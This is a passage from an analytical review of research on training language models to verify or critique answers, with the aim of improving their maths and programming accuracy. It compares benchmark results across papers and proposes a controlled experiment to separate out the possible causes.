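Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a transfer of skill from judging to solving. They argue that a model that can tell when a solution has gone wrong notices its own errors as it writes, corrects them in time, and uses fewer tokens on unproductive checking.

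### Was the solver any better than before?

The main comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify* leaves out the models as they were before training, and that matters a great deal. If solving practice did little for these models, then matching it is no achievement. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the starting models' scores on MATH, which can be set beside the trained models' scores on the 500-problem subset:

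| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, MATH | 55.2 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| After training to solve, MATH500 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| After training to judge, MATH500 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

The judge-trained models end up within a point of their starting scores, and the solve-trained models end up lower. The problems and settings differ, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful. But the simplest reading of the results on this benchmark is that training to judge did not change solving ability, while training to solve, as run here, reduced it.

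The measured gain from judging practice is larger on harder problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 73.7% on MATH500, 12.9% on the 2024 AIME and 5.2% on the 2025 AIME. The judge-trained version scored 74.7%, 19.4% and 11.7%. The 6.5-point gain on each AIME is about two problems out of 30. The untrained model also ran without its usual chat format, which may have lowered its scores.

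Chen and colleagues do report the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy with voting over 32 answers. Judging practice raised this from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 25.8% on Olympiad problems, larger gains than solving practice gave. Voting usually beats a single answer, yet the starting 52.2% is below the 55.2% in Qwen's own report, so their set-up may underestimate the starting model's accuracy. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed reasoning gains from reinforcement learning and found that the scores given for the starting models were significantly too low.

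Answer length is another possible explanation. Every answer had a limit of 10,240 tokens, and the solve-trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,053 on the 2024 AIME. If its finished answers averaged 5,000 tokens, then 39% of its answers must have hit the limit, and those probably counted as wrong. A model that averages 1,575 tokens on the same problems rarely reaches the limit. Without the starting models' token counts, it is hard to tell whether judging practice shortened the answers or solving practice lengthened them.

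Chen and colleagues tested their explanation directly. They took the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it as unfinished solutions with mistakes added. Each model then continued from these unfinished solutions. The judge-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than both the untrained and the solve-trained models, and the solve-trained model did only marginally better than the untrained one.

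This is the best evidence for the skill they describe, because it includes the untrained model and recovering from errors helps on the task. But a model can also succeed by ignoring the opening and starting again, or by being better at the problems. Testing the models on the same openings without the added mistakes would help separate these explanations. If the judge-trained model's lead were just as large there, error-spotting would not explain it.

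The paper's most practical result is that models scored higher when training alternated between solving and judging, with each judging phase using answers from the solving phase just before it. Average scores at the three model sizes were 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points above training on solving alone. Mixing both rewards into every update gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, so the largest model did worse than with solving alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging adds computation, and these runs matched the number of steps, not the amount of computation.

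### Written checks and critiques

A one-word verdict carries little information about why an answer is wrong. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on both written checks and correct solutions. Adding solutions made the model a better judge on every task, although adding too many made it worse. Adding written checks also made the model better at solving problems than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone.

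They measured the solver by pass@n, so the gain is in coverage and may not appear in a single answer. The gain was larger on two word-manipulation tasks, where a program wrote exact checks, than on GSM8K, where a language model wrote checks that could contain errors. Such checks often include the correct working. In the example of the two streaming services, the check calculates that the discounted pair costs $16. Training on that text therefore gives the model practice in solving the problem as well as judging an answer.

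Critique fine-tuning takes this further. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. The model reads the question and the answer, and ordinary fine-tuning makes the critique more probable. It never trains on the answer itself, and when it later solves problems it writes no critiques. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

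| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating only answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

This table includes the untrained models, and training on critiques beat every kind of imitation. The comparison with imitating GPT-4o's own answers matters most, because the critiques also contain GPT-4o's reasoning. A stronger teacher can't fully explain the gain, since critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini still took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.0%, slightly above the 50.4% from imitating GPT-4o's solutions. Length can't fully explain it either, since critiques about as long as ordinary solutions gave 55.2%. Training on critiques worked better even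 though about 20% of a sample of 50 critiques contained mistakes.

The method also works on a model's own answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the answers and GPT-4o criticised them, the average was 55.1%. So a developer can use a model's failures to improve it as a generator, without lowering their probability or training the model to copy them, if a capable teacher critiques them.

It is less clear how much the failures contribute, because the critiques covered both right and wrong answers and none of these comparisons separates the two. A critique of a right answer also explains how to solve the problem, so 50,000 critiques of right answers might work as well. In that case the benefit would come from the explanations, not from the failures. Training on critiques made the model better at solving problems, but it did not make the model reliable at critiquing its own work. When Wang, Yue and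 Chen had the trained model criticise and revise its answers before replying, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed real errors and flagged correct work.

### Judging when there is no answer key

Unlike the methods above, which all need an answer key or a teacher, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Rahman and colleagues' generator collapsed under this kind of reward.

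Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, use the model's own judgment to choose better labels, but only where it is likely to help. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, looks at the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer:

- At 60% or more, that answer becomes the label. It also serves to train the model's judging, since it is probably right.
- Between 40% and 60%, the most common answer is still the label, but the model does no judging, because at this level its judgments turned out to be no better than the vote.
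- Below 40%, the model checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. Of those that pass more than half their checks, the one with the most votes becomes the label. If none passes, training skips the problem.

The eight milk attempts would fall in the lowest group, because the most common answer, 616, has three votes of eight, or 37.5%. The model would check all five different answers, 616, 700, 665, 441 and 742, by putting each back into the problem. If attempts 4 and 7 had also answered 700, it would have led 616 by four votes to three. With 50% of the votes for 700, the attempts would have fallen in the middle group, and the wrong answer would have become the label without the model checking it.

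These are averages over six benchmarks for two Qwen3 base models, in percent:

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 | 31.1 | 66.1 |
| TTRL, most common answer as label | 32.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 59.5 |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5 | 70.0 | 44.4 | 72.5 |
| GRPO with the true answers | 45.6 | 70.2 | 50.6 | 74.2 |

Plain TTRL lost 12 points of coverage on the smaller model, while TTRL-CoCoV gained nearly 7. Without using any ground-truth answers, TTRL-CoCoV came within about 3 points of GRPO's pass@1 on the smaller model and about 6 on the larger.

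Besides judging, TTRL-CoCoV gives a small bonus to answers that are unusually long or short for their group, to keep the solutions varied. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, the full method averages 42.3% for single answers. Removing the bonus lowers this to 37.0%, and removing the judging as well lowers it only slightly further, to 35.8%. On AMC and on GPQA's science questions, single answers are slightly more accurate with both removed than with only the bonus removed.

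In another test, Li and colleagues kept the bonus but stopped training the judge. Pass@1 on the 2025 AIME fell from 18.2% to 9.8%, and pass@16 from 47.0% to 28.8%. They take this as evidence that the two skills improve together. But the judge also chooses the solver's labels, and an outdated judge chooses worse ones. Worse labels alone may explain the drop, even if practice at judging doesn't improve solving.

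### What judging could teach, and how to find out

Suppose a model judges attempt 2 at the milk problem and learns to reject the answer 700 because Mrs. Lim still has 24 gallons. When it solves the problem itself, it might then check whether she sold all the milk before multiplying by the price. Chen and colleagues have this skill in mind, and it would be a benefit of training on a failed output.

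Learning to judge may simply be another way of practising solving. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the judge's input is the problem and the answer, without the reasoning that produced the answer. The surest way to judge a bare "700" is to work out the problem, get 616 and compare. GRPO then rewards that working whenever the verdict is right. This can reward wrong working too, since a model that gets 665 will also reject 700, but it still favours correct working, because only correct working leads the model to accept 616. The checks in TTRL-CoCoV also start from a bare answer.

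In RL^V, the model gives its verdict in one word, so it has no room to rework the problem. The gain in pass@1 with leave-one-out PPO is therefore better evidence that training to judge, by itself, helps the model solve problems. However, pass@1 fell steeply with GRPO, which is evidence against relying on this benefit.

Some of the gain may also come from causes other than learning to judge. The balanced data gives extra weight to the rarer kind of answer, which for a weak model is the correct kind. Practice of any kind can also teach a model to finish within the limit and state its answer in a readable form. Most of these experiments also used Qwen models on familiar benchmarks. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could answer about a fifth of MATH500 from only the first 60% of each question, but none of the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. On older benchmarks,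 training that only helps a model recall problems would look like better reasoning.

An experiment could separate these explanations with four copies of one starting model, all producing the same number of tokens in training:

| Copy | What it practises |
|---|---|
| A | Solving the problems |
| B | Judging its own right and wrong answers |
| C | The same as B, but with the right and wrong marks shuffled |
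| D | The same as B, but with arbitrary wrong numbers in place of its own wrong answers |

Copy C gets the same texts, format and balance as B but learns nothing about which answers are right, so any lead B has over C must come from the marks. Copy D can reject most of its wrong answers without working through the problem, just as it could reject a claim that Mrs. Lim earned $9,413. If B also beats D, the model learned something from its own mistakes that it could not have learned from arbitrary wrong answers. The test should score one answer per problem, use problems newer than the model, include the model as it was before this training, and set a token limit that nearly every answer stays under.

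Singh and colleagues came closest to this, because they fixed the number of outputs and measured single answers. Their ordinary version matches A. Their joint version split its training between solving and judging, so it is a mixture of A and B, and it did better than the ordinary version on all three sets of programming problems. This is good evidence that adding judging to solving practice can improve a solver, but without C and D it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the failures.
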